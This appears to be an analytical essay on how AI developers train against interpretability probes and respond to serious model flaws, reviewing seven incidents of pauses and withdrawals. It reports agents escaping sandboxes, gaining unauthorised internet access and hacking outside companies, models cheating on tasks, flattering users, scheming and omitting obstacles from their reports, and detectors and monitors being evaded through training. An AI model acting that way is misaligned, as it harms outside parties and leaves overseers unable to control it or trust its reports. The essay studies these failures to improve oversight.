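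The two studies differ in ways that may explain their results. In the number puzzle, the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so the model could earn full marks honestly once it noticed this. In the programming task, the model initially solved only about 20% of the problems. Wong and colleagues also trained their first probe on other kinds of task. A probe they trained on examples of the actual cheating suppressed it much better, though the model's internal activity still shifted in new training runs. The experiments suggest that a penalty produces honesty when the model can score well through honest work and the detector fits the cheating closely enough to leave few ways to gain reward by evading it.

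The recovery of the signal offers only limited reassurance. Fel and colleagues tested their probes by passing the original model's attempts through the trained model. If the trained model had discovered a new way to cheat, its own attempts might not resemble those examples. Fitting a new probe also requires reliable labels. The researchers had them because they could see whether the model had opened the file, but a developer that needs a deception probe often has no such record.

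### The case for using a model's internals in training

Keeping interpretability out of training altogether, as some developers prefer, would mean not using it on flaws that other methods can't reach. Fel and colleagues describe one such flaw. Preference training made OLMo 3, an open model, more likely to abandon its answer when a user challenged it. But a judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the training data, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs of answers barely helped. The model seemed to have learned the trait from the data as a whole, so engineers had no particular set of bad examples to delete.

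Fel and colleagues therefore penalised how much an internal direction for sycophancy influenced the model's preference between two answers. The model could still represent the fact that a user wanted agreement, but it was penalised for relying on it. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this prevented sycophancy from rising while keeping the gains from preference training. The original detector lost only a little of its ability to separate sycophantic answers from others. Because the model can still represent the concept, the penalty may put less pressure on the detector.

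In another approach, preventative steering, engineers add the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the model's parameters. This method does not score the model on a detector's reading. It resembles inoculation prompting, but uses an internal signal instead of an instruction.

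In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that the method only partly worked. They fine-tuned three models on data that made them sycophantic in roughly 90% or more of their answers. At the strongest setting, steering reduced this to between 28% and 76%, depending on the model. It left hallucination, or making things up, at 70% or more in all three.

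It also had unintended effects. Steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 61–91% to 4–22%, a much larger change than the change in hallucination. Steering one model against sycophancy raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the directions evidently affect more than the traits they are named for. A developer using this method would need to retest the whole model, not only the trait the method was meant to prevent.

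Concept ablation deletes a direction from the activations during training so that the model can't learn to use it, but the deletion may be incomplete. Fel and colleagues found that removing a concept's direction in an image classifier could leave information about the concept in how other activations varied together. A standard probe would miss this information, but a more complex one could recover it.

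Developers can also reward openness instead of penalising bad thoughts. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds something to a prompt to push the model towards a particular answer. The model gets the highest reward when it gives that answer and its reasoning admits the influence. This removes the incentive to hide the influence. But a model that ignores the push and doesn't mention it gets no reward, so training could make the model easier to influence as well as more candid. *Features as Rewards* (2026) similarly uses probes to reward factually correct claims, but a model could still learn to make false claims that the probe scores as factual.

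### Keeping a detector out of training

If developers train with one detector and hold another back, they can get some of the benefit of training with a detector and still check the result. Cundy and Gleave recommend holding one back even when the other conditions for honesty are in place.

In the earlier example, training had taught flawed models to evade the first detector, so a model that passed it still had a 45% chance of being flawed. Suppose a second detector, not used in training, misses 10% of the remaining flawed models and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. If the model passes this detector too, the chance falls to about 8%. But if learning to evade the first detector also lets half of the remaining flawed models evade the second, the chance falls only to about 29%.

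Evasion carries over to other detectors in at least some cases. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that weren't used in training fell by 30–34%. These estimates come from three training runs and have wide margins of error, but they show that a detector can lose accuracy even when it isn't part of the reward. All four judges were language models reading the same kind of text, so they probably shared weaknesses.

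A better held-out detector would depend on different evidence. Huang and Hooker found that someone could alter an insurance pricing model so that its explanatory plots looked neutral about a customer's age while its prices for real customers hardly changed. They recommend examining the prices themselves. Similarly, Ofria eventually stopped relying on a separate test and removed any organism that began to replicate faster than its ancestors in the main simulation.

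This is a reason to put the test logs into the coding model's reward and keep the deception probe out of it. The logs record what happened, so the model can't improve its score by disguising a lie. If the new grader worked, the probe should stop firing even though nobody had trained for that result. If the probe kept firing on reports that matched the logs, the engineers would know that one of their tools was wrong.

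A held-out detector becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if engineers never put it in the reward. Suppose they try ten versions of the training method and keep the one that raises the fewest flags. That choice can favor a method that hides the flaw from the detector over one that fixes it, although the selection is far weaker than in RL with thousands of updates. Engineers can slow this decline by using the detector rarely and by keeping some detectors for the final check before release.

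### OpenAI's accidental grading

Developers may also accidentally train against a detector. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some automated graders in its RL could read the chains of thought of the models they were scoring, contrary to its own advice to hide the reasoning from graders. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training runs.

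OpenAI gave two main reasons for thinking the models' reasoning was still informative. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that serious damage was unlikely, which is presumably why it kept the models in use.

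OpenAI had shown a draft to outside researchers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with it. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He estimated about a 3% chance that training had taught them to stop mentioning power-seeking goals, or had a similarly worrying effect.

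The evidence could not exclude that possibility because the effect might be rare. Suppose a model mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. The penalty would apply to 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in every million. Average scores and a general measure of monitoring would barely change. But frontier training is so large that even a very small fraction of it might exceed the RL in most published experiments on the subject. OpenAI's experiments mostly used more affected samples than the released models had, but they tested other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded.

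OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but it withheld the scale of its RL as commercially sensitive. He wrote that the post would not convince a reader who assumed that the company had chosen its evidence to support its conclusion. OpenAI has released data and code for its monitorability tests, so others can check that part more easily.

Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the reward. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training. The post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later found that it had the problem too.

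Inspecting 100 random episodes would very probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 would include none of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had only about a 1% chance of catching an error that affected 1 episode in 10,000, so small exposures require an automatic check like the one OpenAI built.

Keeping GPT-5.4 in use was a reasonable decision. The reviewer thought that even if training had suppressed talk of bad goals, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. He also thought current models were not yet capable enough for their misalignment to pose a catastrophic risk directly. Withdrawing the model would have been a great loss to its users, to guard against a danger he considered unlikely.

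The decision was less sound as a way of learning whether the model was aligned. Clean reasoning from GPT-5.4 Thinking is now weaker evidence of good intentions, and the model could pass the problem on if OpenAI trains later models on its outputs. OpenAI could have reduced both doubts without withdrawing anything, by repeating some of the affected training with the reasoning hidden and looking specifically for rare statements about bad goals. Until then, it would have been prudent to keep the model's outputs out of its successors' training data.

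## What have AI companies done when they found serious flaws?

OpenAI kept GPT-5.4 in use after the grading error and corrected its process, and companies seem to handle most findings in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* summarises a September 2026 Axios report on incidents the two companies were investigating. Most of the incidents had caused no harm outside the companies, and some came from tests that try to provoke misbehaviour. Companies much more rarely withdraw a model, hold one back or halt part of their work. The table compares seven cases in which they did.

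| Case | How the flaw came to light | What stopped, and for how long | What the company changed | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Behaviour: users noticed flattery | The update, for good, about three days after release | Restored the earlier version, then revised its release tests | OpenAI |
| Early Claude Opus 4, disclosed May 2025 | Behaviour: Apollo Research's tests | Release of that version only | Trained the model further and restored missing data | Apollo tested the early version, Anthropic the final one |
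| OpenAI's long-horizon model, disclosed July 2026 | Behaviour during internal use | Internal use, for a period OpenAI did not give | Retrained the model and added monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, July–August 2026 | Logs: a security alert | RL on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Containment, monitoring and the training of later models | Outside groups examined the incident; OpenAI decided when to resume |
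| Anthropic's test incidents, July–August 2026 | Logs: a review of 141,006 test runs | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than the models | Anthropic, which also commissioned an outside safety organisation |
| OpenAI's training incident, 20 September 2026 | Monitoring of a training run | The run, after a delay of about two and a half hours; then frontier training, evaluation and tool use, for 11 days | Containment, monitoring and shutdown systems | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research had not verified its repairs to weaknesses they had found |
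| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Behaviour: internal tests | The planned October release, for good | Released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead | OpenAI; outside groups tested the hacking and biology skills of GPT-6.2 |

None of the seven cases clearly began with someone examining a model's internals. The September incident is the only possible exception, but OpenAI doesn't use its probes on frontier RL runs, so the alert probably came from a model reading the agent's reasoning and actions. Companies stopped because of what a model had done, though interpretability may have helped explain some of the flaws.

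### Models withdrawn or held back

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. By the company's own account, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began to restore the earlier version the next day.

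The update had combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The grader in the hypothetical coding model had much the same fault, because it rewarded the model for pleasing the user. A rollback worked well because the flaw came from a single recent update, and OpenAI had an earlier version that millions of people had already used.

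Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because standard evaluations and trials with a small share of users looked good. It later said this was the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the evidence was only qualitative.

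Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version, either publicly or internally. Anthropic agreed that the early version had serious problems. In particular, it followed harmful system prompts too readily, partly because Anthropic had accidentally left a dataset out of its training. The company restored the data, trained the model further and released it after its own tests suggested that the problem was largely gone.

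This was a sensible repair, since Anthropic had found a specific omission and could correct it. But Apollo's published assessment covered the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the later one no longer deserved the warning. The project never stopped. Apollo advised against releasing one version of the model, and Anthropic could follow that advice without delaying the work much.

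GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model over its behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and authorisation, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's more specific explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

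OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. On 17 November, about seven weeks after the decision became public, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg did not report what happened to the GPT-6.1 base model, which makes it hard to judge how much OpenAI changed. If OpenAI kept the base model and repeated only the post-training, GPT-6.2 would still have any flaw that came from pre-training. Seven weeks is a short time to train a new base model from scratch, so OpenAI may well have reused the old one, though it could also have already had another model in development.

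It is also unclear how far the replacement solved the problem. According to its system card, as thezvi quotes it, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, since the card compares it with GPT-6 Astra. But a user who relies on the model's reports would have been slightly better served by GPT-6 Astra, the September version.

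thezvi also argues that similar scores are a sign of lost ground, because more capable models are harder to keep aligned and better at recognising tests. This goes a little too far, because a company that holds misbehaviour steady while its models become more capable has achieved something. But the harm from each lapse can grow with the model's abilities, so the same rate of lapses may no longer be acceptable.

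### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a more complete rework. The company had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of employees then used it under monitoring and saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, the model published results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only on the company's chat system.

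Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction of this kind, but the new one often kept trying. This persistence caused the flaw but also made the model useful, so OpenAI couldn't simply train it away. The company paused internal use and looked for a narrower cause. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the new model to remember them helped it stay within its limits for longer.

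OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows a task from start to finish, because each step of a long task may look harmless even if the result is something no one would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to look more closely. This limits the harm from a false alarm, since the user can let the work continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed case was a failed attempt to reach other employees' machines, which some readers would not consider minor. The comparison is also rough because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model may act differently when a task is replayed.

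OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account, and by publication it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. This is the best example among the seven of a pause that led to a change in the model as well as its surroundings. OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted, and it reported no outside check.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators were linking another group of its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been in internal tests of hacking ability, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the dates on which OpenAI could have stopped the agents.

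In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent communicating without permission and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The managers who dealt with this second warning did not know how significant the May incident was. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed the weakness it knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. Engineers finished rebuilding on 8 July, and by then the agents had internet access again. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI began investigating on 19 July because of its own security alert.

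OpenAI first responded with a patch and an immediate restart, but the patch failed within hours or days. The engineers had treated the problem as a fault in one service and did not yet understand that the agents were looking for ways around their restrictions and would probably look for another. Arbital's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy describes this situation well, although it was written about much more capable systems.

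OpenAI's second response was far broader. It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also quarantined the parameters of Internal Model 1, paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August.

Only part of this was a response to the flaw. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, the model it was about to release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This pause was a response to a capability, and Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging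 Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It is therefore hard to know how much work OpenAI would have stopped if it had discovered only the misbehaviour.

OpenAI's investigation found causes in the training as well as in the sandbox. During one of the training runs behind Internal Model 1, agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment and communicated without permission. Some of this probing had helped them cheat on their tasks, and training had reinforced it. The tests then made matters worse because they included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents had no accepted way to give up. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

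OpenAI changed its training in response. New graders assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and they reward it for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training environments teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their permissions. These changes amount to a redesign of part of the training method, but OpenAI applied them to later models and left the faulty one in quarantine.

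GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, provides some evidence that the changes worked. OpenAI built a test, based on the incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

It is easy to read too much into a test that finds no failures. If none of n independent attempts fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 attempts, that is about 1%, and an agent with that failure rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million tasks. A model may also behave better in the test than elsewhere. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability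 across settings.

OpenAI reports a smaller improvement in a broader comparison. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The two results measure different things, but one would expect this gap between them if the new training worked best in situations like the one that inspired it.

Outsiders had a larger role here than in the earlier cases. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its account of the intrusion, while METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own report. All three examined what had gone wrong, but OpenAI itself decided that its repairs were good enough to resume training.

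### The September pause

On 20 September 2026, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, an internal research model gained limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware reported that the new monitoring alerted staff promptly, but the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

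The failed automatic stop can't fully explain the delay, because a person already knew about the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. They may have believed the automatic stop had worked. If so, having it was worse than having none for those two and a half hours, because people who know they have no automatic stop will use the manual one.

In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the alarm came more than 30 hours before the break-in, so a delay of two and a half hours would still have left staff more than a day to respond. The same delay might matter more with a faster agent, or one that was closer to its target when the alarm went off.

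OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A spokesperson told Axios that the company would resume once it had "additional safeguards and alignment improvements" in place. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside, including those for logging and authentication. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also cut off all internet access during frontier training. Its reason, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, was the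 current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

That reason amounts to an admission that OpenAI does not yet trust its models enough to train them with a connection. It also suggests that the promised alignment improvements were the smaller part of what changed. Nearly everything the company reported about the restart concerned containment, monitoring or shutdown. OpenAI may also have changed the model's training, but 11 days is very little time to retrain a frontier model and show that the new version behaves differently.

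Three weeks later, on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

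OpenAI's own search gave only limited reassurance. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. A difficult route could still exist, and the July agents had shown how long such agents will keep trying. OpenAI also used its own AI agents as the attackers in the search, so they may have had some of the same blind spots as the monitors.

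### Anthropic's halt

When OpenAI announced its two-week halt in August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks that summer. The two statements are not strictly contradictory, because Anthropic had stopped much less than OpenAI, but anyone who relied on the first would have been misled about how the company was responding to its own incidents.

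Anthropic found those incidents when it searched the logs of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude had internet access. In three cases, Claude had hacked real companies during tests of its security skills. That is about one run in 47,000, so the problem would almost certainly not have appeared in a few hundred ordinary tests.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but someone had configured the tests to allow it. This defence is partly reasonable, because attacking a supposedly simulated target does not show that a model would attack a real one. It also suits the company, because a fault in the test set-up requires no retraining. Anthropic could support its explanation by repeating the tests in a sealed environment, with clear signs that the target was real, and counting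 how often the models stopped.

The company has also reported some improvement in the models. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, tried to get around its boundaries about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic rated every attempt low in severity. In two new tests without safeguards, Opus 5.5 tried to escape or tamper with its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic designed those tasks so that a model could solve them only by escaping, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. These figures don't show that the summer's halt caused the improvement, and Anthropic may have planned the relevant training long before the halt.

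### How often did companies change the model itself?

In five of the seven cases, the company replaced, retrained or withdrew a model. OpenAI went back to the old GPT-4o, retrained its long-horizon model, quarantined Internal Model 1 and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 further. In the other two, OpenAI's September incident and Anthropic's test incidents, almost all the reported changes were to the setup around the model rather than the model itself.

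OpenAI's new graders after July are the strongest case for calling a response a redesign, because they changed the training method by changing what it rewards. Anthropic also addressed a cause of the flaw when it restored a dataset, but this returned training to what the company had originally intended. OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to a version trained without the faulty reward. It isn't clear what OpenAI changed between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. In the seven cases, no company reported giving up its basic approach of pre-training followed by RL, or rebuilding a base model because of a flaw.

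The type of flaw seems to explain much of the pattern. When a model flatters people or misreports its work, the misbehaviour is in the product itself and a sandbox can't contain it, so the company has to change the model or stop offering it. When an agent leaves its test environment, the company can build a better one in days, while new training takes weeks and its effects are harder to verify. It therefore makes sense to repair containment first. But once containment is better and work has resumed, people may feel little urgency about correcting the agent's tendency to leave its environment.

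In a test OpenAI created after July, running a model with the public ChatGPT's software and system prompt could reduce its tendency to compromise the company's infrastructure more than 100-fold, without retraining. But if those protections cut the rate from 10% to 0.1%, for example, there would still be 100 attempts in 100,000 runs. The rate would also return to 10% whenever someone ran the model without them, as OpenAI had done in the July tests.

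The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a later update can also undo improvements to a model. Astra's predecessor got a perfect score on OpenAI's test for staying within authorised limits. A few weeks later, OpenAI withheld Astra, partly because it was not good enough at staying within those limits. The company may have raised its standard or used harder tests. If not, a single update undid the improvement, much as an update had weakened GPT-4o's resistance to flattering users.

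### Did one pause prevent the next incident?

Pauses and repairs have a poor record of preventing further incidents. The long-horizon model's pause ended several weeks before 20 July, but its lessons had not been applied to the hacking evaluations. None of OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered the tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. The repair of 5 July lasted three days at most. Another unauthorised connection occurred in September, after the much longer pause in August.

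Disclosures since then make the record look worse than it is, because many of the incidents may date from before OpenAI's pauses. In September, the Australian prime minister revealed that OpenAI's agents had breached a government portal for health statistics, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed US government websites. By late October, the company, which had been searching old logs since July, had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. The Australian breach, for example, happened no later than early July, because OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency.

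The September incident was also much less serious than the one in July. In July, agents broke into other companies' systems, and OpenAI's alert came about eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. In September, one model reached a public chatbot, and the alert came within 15 minutes. If the August pause was meant to make the next incident smaller and easier to catch, it probably succeeded.

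It is harder to say how much of that was due to the pause. The monitoring was directly responsible, and OpenAI could in principle have installed it while training continued. The pause kept agents from causing new trouble in the meantime and let the company move staff from other projects to security and alignment. It also gave those staff a reason to hurry, since every day of delay held up the next model. Without a comparable company that installed the same monitoring and didn't pause, nobody can separate the effects of the pause from those of the monitoring.

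How the engineers used their time seems to have mattered more than how much they had. On 5 July they closed the one weakness they knew about, much as AECL had corrected the switch it suspected in the Therac-25. After the September pause, which was shorter than the one in August, OpenAI removed all internet access from frontier training. This more general protection should help against weaknesses nobody has found, as AECL's later hardware circuit did against undiagnosed faults.

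That protection covers training, and it is too early to judge how well it works. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after the restart, which is less than the 54 days that passed in the summer between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Monitoring is now faster, so a period without alerts is better evidence of safety than it was then, but only if the monitors cover everything the agents do. The weaknesses METR and Redwood found were in that coverage.

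## When is stopping worth what it costs?

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 held up its work for days or weeks, and reworking a training method can take much longer. A redesign is worth the delay if it removes enough risk:

(risk after a patch − risk after a redesign) × loss > cost of delay

Risk here means the chance that the flaw still leads to severe harm after the repair, and loss means how bad that harm would be. To be compared, the loss and the cost of delay must be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. The risk after a patch is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on whether the flaw is local or lies in the training method.

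### Choosing between a patch and a redesign

Suppose the hypothetical coding model's false test reports could lead to a loss of 100,000 units. A patch leaves a 2% chance of that loss if the fault is systemic and a 0.1% chance if it is local. A redesign leaves a 0.2% chance in either case, slightly more than a patch leaves if the fault is local, because the new method has no track record.

If the engineers think there is a 30% chance that the fault is systemic, the risk after a patch is:

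0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.67%

The expected loss is then 670 units after a patch and 200 after a redesign, so the redesign is better if the delay it causes adds less than 470 units of loss. If the chance of a systemic fault is only 5%, the expected loss after a patch falls to 195 units, and patching is slightly better even if a redesign takes no time.

Evidence about the type of fault can therefore change the decision. In the earlier example, the return of a repaired flaw in a different form raised the chance of an unsound method from about 27% to about 69%. With the losses used here, that would raise the delay worth accepting from about 410 units to about 1,210. The result is just as sensitive to the 2% risk assumed to remain after a systemic fault is patched. If that risk were 1%, a redesign would be worth only 170 units of delay at the original 30% chance of an unsound method.

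### The value of a diagnosis

Now suppose a redesign would cost 600 units in delay. Its total expected cost is 800 units, compared with 670 for a patch, so a developer that had to choose immediately should patch. But if the fault turned out to be systemic, the patch would cost 2,000 units and the developer would wish it had redesigned. A developer that could find out first would redesign only if the fault was systemic:

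0.3 × 800 + 0.7 × 100 = 310

Knowing which kind of fault it has before choosing a fix would save the developer 360 units compared with patching straight away, so it should be willing to pay up to that much to find out. If each day of delay costs 10 units, the redesign takes 60 days, and a diagnosis is justified if it takes up to 36 days. A short pause for diagnosis can therefore be worthwhile when an immediate redesign is not.

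| Chance that the fault is systemic | Cost of patching now | Cost of redesigning now | Cost if the developer finds out first | Most that a diagnosis is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 195 | 800 | 135 | 60 |
| 30% | 670 | 800 | 310 | 360 |
| 50% | 1,050 | 800 | 450 | 350 |
| 90% | 1,810 | 800 | 730 | 70 |

The fourth column leaves out the cost of the investigation. A diagnosis is most valuable when a patch and a redesign look about equally good, here at about 37%. It is worth much less to a developer that is already nearly sure of the answer.

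Engineers also make mistakes in real investigations. If they identified each type of fault correctly only 80% of the time, the diagnosis would be worth 190 units, or about 19 days, at a 30% chance.

The developer may not have to stop work to get this information. Engineers could train two copies of the coding model with different graders while staff kept using the current one. A pause would then be justified only if it prevented harm during the investigation or kept further training from strengthening the flaw.

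In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, judges an industry-wide slowdown partly by what developers would learn from it. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks models now provide rich evidence about what goes wrong, and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He does not estimate by how much, and a year is far longer than any developer has paused.

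### What the calculation leaves out

A developer bears most of the burden of a delay, while much of the harm would fall on others. The calculation leaves this out. If the developer expected to bear only 10% of the loss, it would accept up to 47 units of delay for a redesign at a 30% chance, rather than 470. Even a developer that estimated every risk honestly would therefore patch in many cases where a redesign would be better for the public.

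Delay can hurt the public too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up medical research. The people who would have benefited from an earlier release are hard to count, but leaving them out understates the harm of a pause.

The example also covers only one model. A systemic fault will carry over to later models made with the same method, so a redesign that protected three models in a row could be worth about three times as much. Most of the delay would happen only once.

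Expected values can also be a poor guide to rare disasters. In the calculation, a 0.2% chance of losing 100,000 units equals a certain loss of 200. That is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, but a society might give up much more than 200 units to avoid a small chance of a loss it could not recover from.

The probabilities are judgements. Two competent engineers could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the risk that remains after a patch, and a result like 670 units would not show that disagreement.

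### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018, US aviation regulators faced a similar choice and let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed that October after a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive eight days later, reminding pilots how to respond to this kind of malfunction. The FAA had already decided to require a change to MCAS, which it expected by July 2019, and the directive served as a patch until then.

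On 3 December, FAA staff estimated the risk of relying on the directive without ever changing MCAS. They predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second crash, bringing the fleet to 387. MCAS also played a key part in that crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The two crashes killed 346 people. The US grounding lasted 20 months, until November 2020.

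The committee presents the FAA's forecast of 15 crashes as one crash every two years, but most of them would have come later, when the fleet was much larger. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, the forecast would amount to about one crash for every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. A fleet of about 350 would do roughly 200 years of flying in total during the seven months before the expected repair. The chance of a crash in that time would be about 2%, which makes the FAA's decision not to ground the aircraft easier to understand.

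However, the estimate assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would respond incorrectly when MCAS malfunctioned, and there was already evidence against this. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA. A different crew had reportedly saved the Lion Air jet the day before it crashed, so one of the two crews known to have faced the malfunction in service had failed to recover.

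If 1 pilot in 4 responded incorrectly, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 40%. If the FAA's staff had thought there was just a 10% chance that the error rate was this high, their overall estimate of the crash risk would have risen from about 2% to about 6%. About two-thirds of that risk would have come from the possibility that their assumption was wrong. A developer calculating the risk of continuing should also include the chance that its main assumption is wrong.

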